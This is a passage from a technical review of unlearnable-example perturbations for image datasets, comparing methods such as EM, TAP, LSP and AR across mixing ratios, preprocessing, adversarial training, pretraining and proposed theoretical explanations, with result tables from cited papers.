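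One possible reason is that the weights on the perturbation keep growing and also affect the scores of clean images. If $v$ has random signs, a clean photograph $x$ gets an additional score of $S\,v\cdot x$, which is unrelated to its label and can outweigh the score from the content. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all weights, could also remove content features that the gradient no longer reinforces.

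Another reason deep networks lose accuracy is probably that their features get worse late in training on AR or class-wise random noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the noise continually corrupting the weights. The same filters process the picture and the perturbation, so improving a filter for one can make it worse for the other. Logistic regression has no filters, so it can't reproduce this effect.

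### Where the linear calculation stops

The calculation depends only on the perturbation's size and its agreement with the label, so it can't explain why class-wise EM noise takes effect sooner than class-wise random noise with the same budget. A likely reason is that the EM surrogate finds patterns that convolutional networks respond to strongly from the start, which a calculation based on individual pixels would not capture.

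AR perturbations are a more serious problem for the calculation. They nearly cancel out within each class, so their calculated effect on the first gradient step is almost zero, which wrongly implies that they are harmless.

The formula could still apply to the network's features instead of the image's pixels. A filter's response to an AR pattern varies more widely for some classes than for others, and a ReLU turns this difference in spread into a difference in average by setting negative responses to zero. Even random filters could therefore provide a feature that agrees with the label. If so, gradients could favour AR patterns in the same way that they favour class-wise noise, but only in networks with suitable filters. Calculating the strength of this effect would require knowing the features in advance, and these change during training.

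TAP doesn't fit the calculation for a different reason. Its perturbations have little influence when moved to other pictures, and the network's features keep improving throughout training. The calculation predicts instead that the network should learn these linearly separable perturbations as a marker and stop learning about the picture.

Logistic regression can represent what TAP probably does, which is to make the classifier learn a real feature backwards. Suppose a faint feature averages $+0.2$ in clean cats and $-0.2$ in clean dogs, and the noise adds $-0.5$ to the cats and $+0.5$ to the dogs. The feature now averages $-0.3$ in the training cats and $+0.3$ in the training dogs, so the first gradient step moves its weight in the wrong direction. The classifier learns to treat a cat feature as evidence for "dog" and applies this rule to clean cats. Since it needs the feature to fit the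 training labels, lowering the loss strengthens the feature's weight instead of starving it of gradient.

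## What happens when clean and perturbed data are mixed

Most of the experiments so far perturbed every training image. Someone who collects photographs from many sources will usually have some clean ones too, and a network trained on the mixture stays accurate. The clean images might account for all of that accuracy, so the proper test is to compare this network with a second one trained on the clean images alone. Liu and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of unlearnability. If 30% of the images are clean, a network trained on the full set should perform as though it had trained only on that 30%.

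### What the perturbed part adds

Yu and colleagues made the comparison with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Share perturbed | Clean part alone | With EM images added | With TAP images added | With LSP images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |

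When 90% of the training images were perturbed, adding those 45,000 images to the clean ones raised accuracy by about three points. Clean versions of the same images would have raised it by twelve points, to the 94.7% that the network reaches when trained on the full clean dataset. The perturbed images therefore provided about a quarter of the benefit of clean ones.

Liu and colleagues ran the 90% comparison for eight methods, including PIL, which computes its perturbations from a linear classifier.

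| Method | Clean tenth alone | With perturbed images added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 69.36 | 70.37 | 1.0 |
| NTGA | 70.04 | 71.49 | 1.5 |
| AR | 77.96 | 79.55 | 1.6 |
| LSP | 71.12 | 74.30 | 3.2 |
| SEP | 77.96 | 82.47 | 4.5 |
| REM | 70.05 | 74.86 | 4.8 |
| PIL | 68.78 | 74.81 | 6.0 |
| TAP | 71.08 | 80.40 | 9.3 |

All eight gains are positive, but the individual gains are unreliable. The figures in the "clean tenth alone" column all come from training on 5,000 clean images, yet they range from 68.78% to 77.96%, a wider spread than most of the gains. A second measurement of the PIL mixture gave 76.97% instead of 74.81%.

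TAP's large gain fits the earlier evidence that networks learn useful features from TAP images. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) provides similar evidence. With only 2,500 clean images in the mixture, accuracy was 75.6% for a strengthened form of EM, and 82.1% and 84.2% for two strengthened forms of adversarial noise. Each mixture had the same number of clean images, so the difference probably comes from the perturbed images. However, Yu and colleagues found no advantage for TAP at 90%.

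Liu and colleagues compared the gains from perturbed images with the gains from extra clean images. In the mixture with 5,000 clean images, adding 45,000 PIL images helped less than adding 5,000 more clean ones would have. In the other mixtures they tested, the gain from the perturbed images never exceeded the gain from 10,000 extra clean ones.

Even these small gains may come from longer training rather than from anything in the perturbed images. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 passes in batches of 128 images, which gives a network about 39,000 weight updates on the full mixture but only about 4,000 on 5,000 clean images. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues resampled the clean images to keep the dataset at its original size. With 20,000 distinct clean images, the network reached 88.56%, while their other runs on that many clean images, apparently without resampling, reached between 83.95%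 and 87.69%. Adding 30,000 PIL images instead gave 88.43%, so training longer on the clean images helped about as much as adding perturbed ones.

The perturbed photographs still contain useful information. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from all the training images with a low-pass filter, which weakens most perturbations. Training on the filtered clean tenth alone gave 75.49% accuracy, and adding filtered images perturbed by any of five earlier methods raised this to between 83.28% and 85.78%. Extra weight updates are unlikely to explain most of that gain, because adding the same number of images with perturbations designed to survive the filter gave 77.76%.

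### Perturbing only some classes

The outcome is very different when whole classes are perturbed. Yu and colleagues used LSP to perturb one, three or five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on clean test images from those classes was 2.7%, 0.6% and 2.9% respectively, while accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.2% and 94.7%. EM gave nearly the same results.

They also perturbed the photographs of 50 people in WebFace, a face dataset with 10,575 identities. The network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test photographs, and everyone else in more than 80% of theirs. In a similar test, Fowl and colleagues measured an accuracy of 8% with targeted TAP and 16% with EM.

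Accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10 classes is well below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the network relies on the perturbation to recognize them. If only the birds are perturbed, every training image with the perturbation is a bird and every image without it is something else. A clean bird at test time has no perturbation, so the network gives it another label. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that networks often assigned images from the perturbed classes to clean classes, but rarely the reverse.

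When the perturbed images are instead chosen at random from all classes, the training set also contains clean images of birds labeled "bird". The network cannot fit those without learning something about birds. How well perturbing photos protects a person may therefore depend less on the overall share of perturbed data than on whether the training set includes clean, labeled photos of that person.

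### The perpendicular-gradient explanation

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why perturbed images don't stop a network from learning from clean ones. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training images is perturbed. For a network with weights $\theta$, let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss on the clean images and $L_u(\theta)$ the average loss on the perturbed ones. The training loss is then

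$$L(\theta)=\alpha L_u(\theta)+(1-\alpha)L_c(\theta).$$

A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the clean loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement of the weights:

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx\nabla L_c\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)=-\eta\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big].$$

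All gradients here are taken at $\theta_t$, and $\|\nabla L_c\|$ is the length of the clean gradient. Liu and colleagues assume that the two average gradients are perpendicular throughout training. Their product $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u$ is then zero, which leaves

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

The clean loss falls as if the network were training on the clean images alone with a learning rate of $(1-\alpha)\eta$. With 90% of the data perturbed, each step reduces the clean loss by about a tenth as much, but a pass through the mixture has ten times as many steps as a pass through the clean images. After the same number of passes, the network should have learned about as much from the clean images as it would have by training on them alone.

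The formula is a first-order approximation. The next term is $\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top Hg$, where $g=\nabla L$ is the full gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_c$. Because $g$ includes the gradient from the perturbed images, those images can change the clean loss even when the two gradients are perpendicular. Training started at a learning rate of 0.1, which may be large enough for this term to matter.

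The evidence for the assumption is also limited. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. For the eight methods, it was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training. After one pass it was 1.000 for TAP, SEP and AR, and for AR it stayed above 0.97 until the fourth pass. It was not close to zero for every method until about the tenth pass, when it ranged from −0.093 to 0.006. The high early values contradict the assumption that the gradients are perpendicular throughout training, though they are unsurprising, since a network that is not yet sensitive to the perturbations responds almost identically to clean and perturbed images.

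These measurements also come from networks trained only on perturbed data, and they compare clean and perturbed versions of the same photographs. In a mixture, the network fits clean images too, and the clean and perturbed parts contain different photographs, so the angle could be quite different.

Even a small departure from perpendicular can matter when most of the data is perturbed. Relative to the clean term in the formula, the size of the term that the assumption removes is

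$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\cos\varphi\cdot\frac{\|\nabla L_u\|}{\|\nabla L_c\|},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. At $\alpha=0.9$ the first factor is 9. If the gradients had equal lengths, a cosine of −0.08 would cancel 72% of the progress on the clean loss. The explanation therefore also needs the perturbed gradient to be short, which is plausible once the network has fitted the perturbations and its loss on them is low. But if that gradient is short enough, it hardly affects the clean loss at any angle, and the assumption is unnecessary.

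Exact perpendicularity would also mean that the perturbed images don't help to lower the clean loss, which is hard to reconcile with the gains of three to six points for LSP and PIL. The positive cosines early in training could explain some of these gains. Alternatively, the perturbed images may improve test accuracy without lowering the loss on the clean training images, since a network can also reduce that loss by memorising those images.

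The formula explains why the network still learns from clean data when most of the data is perturbed, but not why it learns so little from perturbed data alone. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives zero change in the clean loss only because steps on perturbed images are already assumed to have no effect on it.

### Perturbations designed to survive mixing

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) attributes the weakness of earlier methods to a conflict in the two-level objective. The owner wants a high loss on clean data, but training on a mixture of clean and perturbed data lowers the loss on clean data from the same source.

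Their method trains two networks side by side. The first is trained on clean images plus images with random wrong labels, and the second on clean images plus perturbed images with correct labels. After each training step, the method adjusts the perturbations to bring the second network's weights closer to those of the first, which is designed to perform badly. This avoids working directly with the loss on clean data.

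At the usual budget of 8/255, this had little effect. With 80% of the data perturbed, ResNet-18 still reached 90.9% on CIFAR-10. At 25/255, accuracy fell to 60.2%, or 57.8% if the owner knew which clean images would be in the mixture. The larger budget alone does not explain the fall, because EM, TAP, LSP and AR at 25/255 left accuracy between 87.2% and 90.9%.

At every mixing ratio, Yu and Sakuma compare their results with a clean-data accuracy of 94.1% or 94.2%, which appears to come from training on the full clean dataset. A fairer baseline is the 84% to 87% that other papers report for training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10. Accuracy with their perturbations is still roughly 25 points below that baseline. Perturbed images can therefore interfere with learning from clean ones, at least when the perturbation budget is three times the usual one.

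### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to achieve this within 8/255. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given distribution of images and labels:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c p(y=c\mid x)\big].$$

If 70% of the images that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, the best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images.

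No two photographs in a dataset are exactly alike, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from similar ones:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1[y_j=c]$ is 1 if image $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a similarity score that shrinks with distance. For photographs, the method measures distance between ResNet-18 features. It then changes the images in small steps to raise the estimated Bayes error, which moves images of different classes closer together in that feature space.

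They prove that, with a small enough step size, the estimate for the perturbed training set is at least as high as for the original, even if some images have to stay clean. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate increases, and it doesn't cover the accuracy of a trained network.

A high Bayes error in the training data also does not limit accuracy on clean test images. Replacing 30% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random wrong ones raises the Bayes error to at least 0.3, but the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. A classifier that learns the most common label can still do very well on clean data.

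It is also doubtful that the true Bayes error rises much, because its definition covers every possible classifier, including a person, and people can still recognise the perturbed photographs. The increase is in an estimate based on one network's features.

On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and accuracy after training on fully perturbed data was 28.12%. Even if 0.2453 were the true Bayes error, it would allow about 75% accuracy on the perturbed distribution, so it cannot by itself explain the 28.12% accuracy.

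Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding images with error-minimizing (EM) perturbations raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding images perturbed by their own method lowered it to 69.68%. This supports their claim that their perturbations still reduce accuracy when mixed with clean data, but not their explanation of why.

Moving images towards other classes in a network's feature space is similar to what untargeted TAP does. But when Yu and colleagues added TAP images to a clean half of the data, accuracy barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.2%, so this similarity does not explain the damage either.

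## Changing the network, the preprocessing or the task

Someone without clean images can still try to get around the perturbations by altering the images before training, training the network differently, or starting from a pretrained one. Each change that restores accuracy is a clue to where the harmful signal lies. For example, if converting a dataset to greyscale restores accuracy, the signal depended on colour. But this doesn't show what kind of signal it was, because removing fine detail would help whether that detail was a meaningless marker or a real feature of the wrong class.

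### Removing colour and fine detail

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 data after several kinds of preprocessing, including converting the images to greyscale, shuffling the red, green and blue channels at random, and JPEG compression. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds fine waves more coarsely than broad ones, and lower quality settings make all the rounding coarser. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

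| Training data | Usual cropping and mirroring | Greyscale | Shuffled channels | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45 | 88.84 | 91.99 | 87.87 | 83.90 |
| EM | 24.82 | 89.15 | 57.64 | 55.12 | 80.94 |
| LSP | 23.92 | 82.79 | 73.04 | 34.72 | 79.34 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 70.55 | 56.21 | 63.48 | 74.64 |
| REM | 23.24 | 69.35 | 64.37 | 82.85 | 82.79 |
| AR | 17.57 | 38.38 | 14.25 | 86.53 | 83.35 |
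| TAP | 19.11 | 19.38 | 13.56 | 78.69 | 83.14 |
| PIL | 12.87 | 17.01 | 10.88 | 50.87 | 76.71 |

Converting the images to greyscale raises accuracy on EM data to the level of clean data but does not help with TAP data, while moderate JPEG compression helps much more with TAP than with EM. The signal in EM data therefore depends mainly on colour, and the signal in TAP data mainly on fine detail that remains in a grey image. AR also depends on fine detail, as expected, since its rule links neighbouring pixels.

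Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted average (the weights are about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11). If a perturbation's three channels are unrelated, its grey version keeps about two thirds of its typical size. Yet greyscale still raised accuracy on LSP data to 82.79%. This is probably because the three channels of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so photographs vary less in colour than in brightness. A faint pattern is therefore easier to pick out in colour than in brightness, where edges and shadows can hide it.

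LSP withstands JPEG compression unusually well, probably because of its patch size. The patches measure 8 by 8 pixels, the same as JPEG's blocks. If the two line up, the perturbation changes only the average of each block, which JPEG stores precisely. With standard settings, JPEG rounds a block's average brightness to steps of about 5 levels out of 255 at quality 20 and about 10 at quality 10. The LSP patterns in this experiment typically changed a pixel value by 4.6 levels. Accuracy was only 54.04% at quality 20 but rose to 79.34% at quality 10, which fits these step sizes.

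The scale of the pattern explains better than linear separability why PIL and LSP resist JPEG compression and TAP does not. Liu and colleagues suggest that PIL and LSP resist it because they rely on linear separability, which may be a more fundamental way to make data unlearnable. But EM and TAP perturbations are also almost perfectly linearly separable, and TAP data becomes learnable after moderate compression.

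The partial recoveries also depend on the training settings. At quality 30, Liu and colleagues measured 70.94% for EM and 67.31% for NTGA, while Zhu and colleagues measured 86.30% and 81.50%. The two groups' results for AR were close, at 87.64% and 88.41%.

Ordinary augmentation can make the damage worse. A ResNet-18 trained on TAP data reached 35.90% accuracy without cropping and mirroring but only 19.11% with them. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced accuracy to 11.64%. Fowl and colleagues applied random image transformations while computing TAP noise, which may be why the noise works better on transformed images.

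Other remedies work against almost every method, so we learn little from them about how the methods differ. Zhu and colleagues tested AVATAR, which cleans the training images with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. It raised accuracy to between 85.13% and 88.72% for the eight kinds of perturbed data they tried, compared with 89.15% for clean data treated the same way. They also tested UEraser, which favours random distortions that raise the training loss. It restored accuracy to 91.41% for EM and 93.32% for AR, but only to 69.63% for REM.

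### Removing linear patterns

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove the linear signal from perturbed images using the weight matrix $W$ of the linear classifier fitted to those images. The matrix has one column for each class. They factor it as $W=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of $W$. They then replace every image $x$ with $x-QQ^\top x$, which removes its component in that space.

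This projection restored most of the accuracy for LSP and the other simple constructions, but accuracy for AR went from 13.77% to 13.03%. The classifier had learned mostly image content from the AR data, so the projection removed some of that content and left the perturbation in place.

Zhu and colleagues report that projection restores accuracy on AR to 84.69%, a very different result. On REM, projection barely helps in both papers, with accuracies of 25.83% and 29.61%. If the higher AR figure is right, the linear classifier must have detected a signal that did not show up in earlier measurements of AR, or the AR data must have differed. The first paper's result fits the known properties of AR patterns better, but nobody has explained the discrepancy.

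A simpler approach is to subtract each class's average image from its training images. This left accuracy at 13.05% for LSP and 12.62% for OPS. The subtraction depends on the label, which is unknown for a test image, so training and test images differ systematically. The projection, by contrast, treats images of every class the same way.

The projection can also remove useful patterns from the photographs themselves. On CIFAR-100, it removes a hundred directions, one for each class, and accuracy after training on clean data fell from 74.14% to 26.78%. Training on data with class-wise random noise reached 51.23% after projection. The difference arises because the projection removes the patterns that the linear classifier learns, which are mostly noise when the noise is present but come from the photographs when the data is clean.

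Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested images that combine OPS with class-wise EM noise. Projection restored accuracy to nearly 90% for either perturbation alone, but only to 39.43% for the combination. Gradient starvation could explain the difference, because if the linear classifier learns mainly one of the two signals, the projection leaves the other in the data.

### Adversarial training

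Adversarial training restores accuracy for a wider range of methods. With changes of up to 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained accuracies of 85.64% for EM, 85.32% for TAP, 84.09% for AR and 86.18% for LSP, compared with 87.16% for clean data. Accuracy reached 87.07% for REM, even though it was designed to withstand adversarial training, but remained at 11.77% for OPS.

Tao and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this in 2021. Adversarial training with the same budget as the perturbations minimises an upper bound on the network's loss on clean data. The core of the argument is short. Let $x'=x+\delta$ be a perturbed image, with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. The original image is $x'-\delta$, so it is among the altered images that adversarial training has to consider:

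$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(f(x'+r),y).$$

A network that has a low loss on the worst alteration of every perturbed image must also have a low loss on the clean originals. This guarantee doesn't cover OPS, which can change a pixel by the whole brightness range, far more than 8/255.

The inequality holds whether the perturbation is a marker, a feature of the wrong class or random noise, so the success of adversarial training can't show which of these had prevented learning.

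Smaller training budgets are more informative because the guarantee doesn't cover them and recovery depends on how fragile the signal is. Zhu and colleagues tested several budgets. Their comparison includes their own method, MI-UE, which makes a network's features for images of the same class as similar as possible, and EntF, an earlier method designed to withstand adversarial training.

| Training data | Standard training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
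|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| AR | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| EM | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| TAP | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |
| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |

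A budget of 2/255 removes the whole effect of AR. Changes that small can evidently disrupt the rule linking neighbouring pixels, which agrees with the earlier finding that random noise makes AR patterns unrecognisable. TAP remains harmful at 2/255 but not at 4/255. The budget at which a network stops relying on a signal therefore depends on the signal, even when the perturbations reduce accuracy by similar amounts under standard training.

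MI-UE is the most resistant method overall. With a defence of 6/255, accuracy was 45.55%, compared with 87.54% for clean data. This is consistent with the bound, because MI-UE perturbations can be as large as 8/255. Even with a defence of 8/255, accuracy is about 15 points below that for clean data. This is also consistent with the bound, which guarantees good performance only if the adversarial training loss is low.

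EntF is nearly harmless under standard training but lowers accuracy by about 10 points under adversarial training. Its perturbations must interfere with something that only adversarially trained networks rely on. How unlearnable a dataset is can therefore depend on the training method.

### Shallow networks and convolution

Zhu and colleagues also trained different types of network on the same perturbed CIFAR-10 data. The two smallest networks had only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

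| Network | Clean | EM | TAP | NTGA | AR | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 39.34 | 56.75 | 17.82 |
| Three fully connected layers | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 44.81 | 62.02 | 14.16 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 44.06 | 73.33 | 10.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 23.11 | 17.41 | 9.95 |
| ViT-B | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.21 | 43.55 | 24.16 | 15.51 |

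EM and NTGA affect the fully connected networks, but AR and TAP don't. The TAP result is surprising because a linear classifier can sort TAP's perturbations almost perfectly, and a two-layer network should be able to use the same signal. But these networks trained on cropped and mirrored images, and a fully connected network has separate weights for each position. When a pattern moves by a few pixels, the weights learned for it no longer match.

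Augmentation could also explain why two results on AR seem to conflict. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's detection test, a two-layer network fitted AR images far better than clean ones, so it must have used the perturbations. But the network in the table got no worse on clean test images, so it probably didn't rely on the perturbations.

Depth alone does not explain these differences. Accuracy on TAP data drops from 61.03% with three fully connected layers to 31.38% with LeNet-5, but LeNet-5 adds convolution as well as more layers. TAP's noise was generated with a ResNet-18 surrogate, so it probably contains local patterns that convolutional filters detect. NTGA, which used fully connected surrogates, harms the fully connected networks more than TAP does. Shallow networks can also be vulnerable, as MI-UE reduces the two-layer network's accuracy to 17.82%. Zhu and colleagues interpret the stronger effect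 on deeper networks in terms of mutual information.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Networks for a new task often start from weights learned on a larger dataset. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with a ten-class one, and trained all the weights on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They compared several perturbation methods, including their own, BAIT, and GUE, which trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.

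| Training data | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

The pretrained network reached 84.10% accuracy on clean data. Li and colleagues argue that pretraining lets the network use the meaning of an image to predict its label, so it can bypass the shortcut. Accuracy on perturbed data fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

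They also added up how far the weights moved during training. The pretrained network's weights moved about as far on EM data as on clean data, and much further than the weights of a network trained from scratch on EM data. The pretrained network's training and test accuracy on EM data rose together, which suggests it was learning from the content of the images.

The last layer was new, so the network had to learn how its features related to the ten labels. Its pretrained features could already help to tell a ship from a bird, but it may still have had to learn to detect the perturbation. This fits the account in which the image content and the perturbation compete for the gradient, with pretraining giving the content a head start. The learning rate may also have contributed, because the pretrained networks trained at 0.001, while training from scratch often starts at 0.1 or higher.

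If pretraining helps by providing useful features, pretraining on similar images should help more, but the evidence is mixed. On perturbed CIFAR-10, networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, which also shows animals and vehicles, did better than those pretrained on SVHN, which shows house numbers. With EM perturbations, for instance, pretraining on CIFAR-100 gave 48.58% and pretraining on SVHN gave 28.33%. But on CIFAR-100 with EM perturbations, pretraining on SVHN gave 62.57% and pretraining on CIFAR-10 only 33.67%.

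*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* instead attributes the recovery to the early layers. In its experiments, a ResNet-18 started from pretrained weights, with some of its four blocks frozen and the rest trained on CIFAR-10.

| Frozen blocks | Clean | EM | NTGA | REM | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained from scratch | 93.40 | 18.47 | 11.83 | 17.25 | 13.91 |
| First | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.34 | 29.38 | 33.61 |
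| Second | 95.37 | 49.74 | 24.55 | 29.91 | 14.59 |
| First and second | 90.54 | 64.93 | 67.12 | 45.76 | 79.27 |
| Third and fourth | 93.42 | 43.15 | 14.57 | 24.83 | 12.41 |

The AR results are the clearest. Freezing both early blocks restores almost all of the lost accuracy, freezing only the first restores some of it, and freezing only the second restores hardly any. It seems that either early block can learn to detect the rule linking neighbouring pixels, but the later blocks can't recover that information if the early ones don't pass it on.

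The paper's explanation is that pretrained early layers act as filters. Photographs have most of their energy in broad, smooth patterns, and early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to those. The perturbations have relatively more energy in finer patterns (middle and high frequencies), so frozen early layers suppress them before they reach the layers still being trained.

In the first two stages of the pretrained network, the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. This is evidence of filtering but not proof, because the images themselves are at least as similar. If the typical pixel value is half the brightness range, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images is then about 0.998. The high similarity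 of the features does show that these early layers don't greatly amplify the perturbation. In networks trained from scratch on the perturbed data, the difference between clean and perturbed features grew with depth.

The paper also strengthened the early layers during pretraining by adding small classifiers that predicted the label from those layers' outputs. Giving these classifiers more weight raised later accuracy from 66.47% to 80.57% on EM data and from 63.88% to 73.12% on AR data. The result supports the idea that the early layters matter. But the added classifiers changed how much class information those layers carried, not just which frequencies they passed on, so the result fits the explanation of Li and colleagues at least as well.

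The two accounts agree on part of the evidence. Li and colleagues also found that freezing either of the first two blocks improved accuracy for several methods, with the largest gain for GUE when they froze the first. Freezing the third or fourth block lowered accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on meaning, because later layers usually represent objects more directly than early ones, so preserving them should have helped.

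LSP is hard to explain by frequency. Its patterns consist of large uniform patches, so much of their energy is at low frequencies, which the early layers should let through. Pretraining without freezing any layers still raised accuracy on LSP data from 13.54% to 54.20%. Filtering probably explains much of the recovery for AR, while the head start for image content probably explains more of it for LSP.

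Whether the surrogate should also be pretrained is less clear. Li and colleagues found that pretraining it made almost no difference to EM: accuracy was 59.84% with a pretrained surrogate and 61.82% without one. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports that perturbations computed from the exact pretrained weights of the later network could reduce its accuracy to 28%. Networks with other pretrained weights had an accuracy of 45% or higher, so these perturbations were specific to one set of weights.

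BAIT shows that pretrained networks can still learn a shortcut. It adds one class's perturbation to images of another class and adjusts the perturbation until a pretrained surrogate predicts the perturbation's label. This trains the perturbation to override the image's content. The perturbation also withstands JPEG compression, with accuracy still only 17.12% at quality 50, so its signal doesn't depend on the finest detail. BAIT's success therefore fits both accounts.

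### Other tasks and other kinds of data

A perturbation that stands for a class label should matter less when the task is not classification. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tests this on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks. A single network learned to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and segment images into regions. EM, OPS and AR perturbations had very little effect on its performance, including on segmentation.

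The paper attributes this to conflicts between the tasks, since a weight change that lowers the loss on one task can raise it on another. A simpler possibility is that a marker for "kitchen" doesn't indicate the depth at each pixel, so the network has to learn features from the picture itself to estimate depth. Scene classification could then use the same features, much as a few clean images allow a network to learn despite the perturbed ones.

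Perturbations can still harm segmentation when it involves naming objects. Li and colleagues applied LSP to Pascal VOC, where a network must outline objects and identify their class. The overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 80.9% to 41.3% for aeroplanes and from 65.8% to 46.9% for boats. It fell for four of the five classes they tested but rose from 35.6% to 50.2% for bicycles.

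The two results are compatible if the perturbation replaces only class information. Taskonomy's 2D segmentation task groups pixels by appearance without naming objects, so a class marker offers no shortcut. In Pascal VOC, a marker could help the network classify a region as an aeroplane but not locate its edges. UnSeg, a method designed for segmentation, lowered scores more than LSP did in all five classes, with the score for boats falling to 19.1%.

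Researchers have also made unlearnable versions of text, voice recordings and 3D point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. We can't tell from the image experiments which explanation applies to these. Text has no colour channels to remove, and a point cloud has no regular grid of neighbouring pixels for an autoregressive rule to link. Perturbations could still act as markers for a label in all three, but testing this would need remedies suited to each kind of data.

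## Three proposed common causes: lower mutual information, linear behaviour and flat loss

Converting images to greyscale makes EM data learnable again but has no effect on TAP data, so the two methods seem to put their signals in different places. Three papers nevertheless look for a common effect of successful perturbations on the network during or after training, since different signals could have the same effect there. They propose three such effects: features that share less information with those of clean images, behaviour closer to a linear model's, and a loss that barely changes when the weights change.

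A network that fails on clean images will differ in many properties from one that succeeds, whatever made it fail. Finding that one of these properties differs in every case is therefore weak evidence that it is a common cause. Stronger evidence comes from changing the property directly and checking whether the network still fails, or from cases where only the property or only the failure occurs.

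### Information shared with clean features

Zhu and colleagues compare a network's features for a clean photograph, $Z=g(X)$, with its features for the perturbed copy, $Z'=g(X')$, where $g$ is the feature extractor. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(Z,Z')=\int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'.$$

The fraction compares how often two feature vectors occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. Mutual information is zero when the features are unrelated and grows as one set predicts the other better.

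ResNet-18 has 512 features, far too many to estimate these probabilities from a few thousand images, so Zhu and colleagues use a substitute called sliced mutual information. They pick one random direction for the clean features and another for the perturbed features, which reduces each image to two numbers. They estimate the mutual information between those numbers from a histogram with 100 bins per axis, and average the result over 2,000 pairs of directions. They do this within each class, then average over the classes.

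| Training data | Estimated mutual information | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7122 | 94.45% |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 94.11% |
| EM | 0.6400 | 24.17% |
| REM | 0.6290 | 22.94% |
| NTGA | 0.6126 | 23.11% |
| TAP | 0.5871 | 11.21% |
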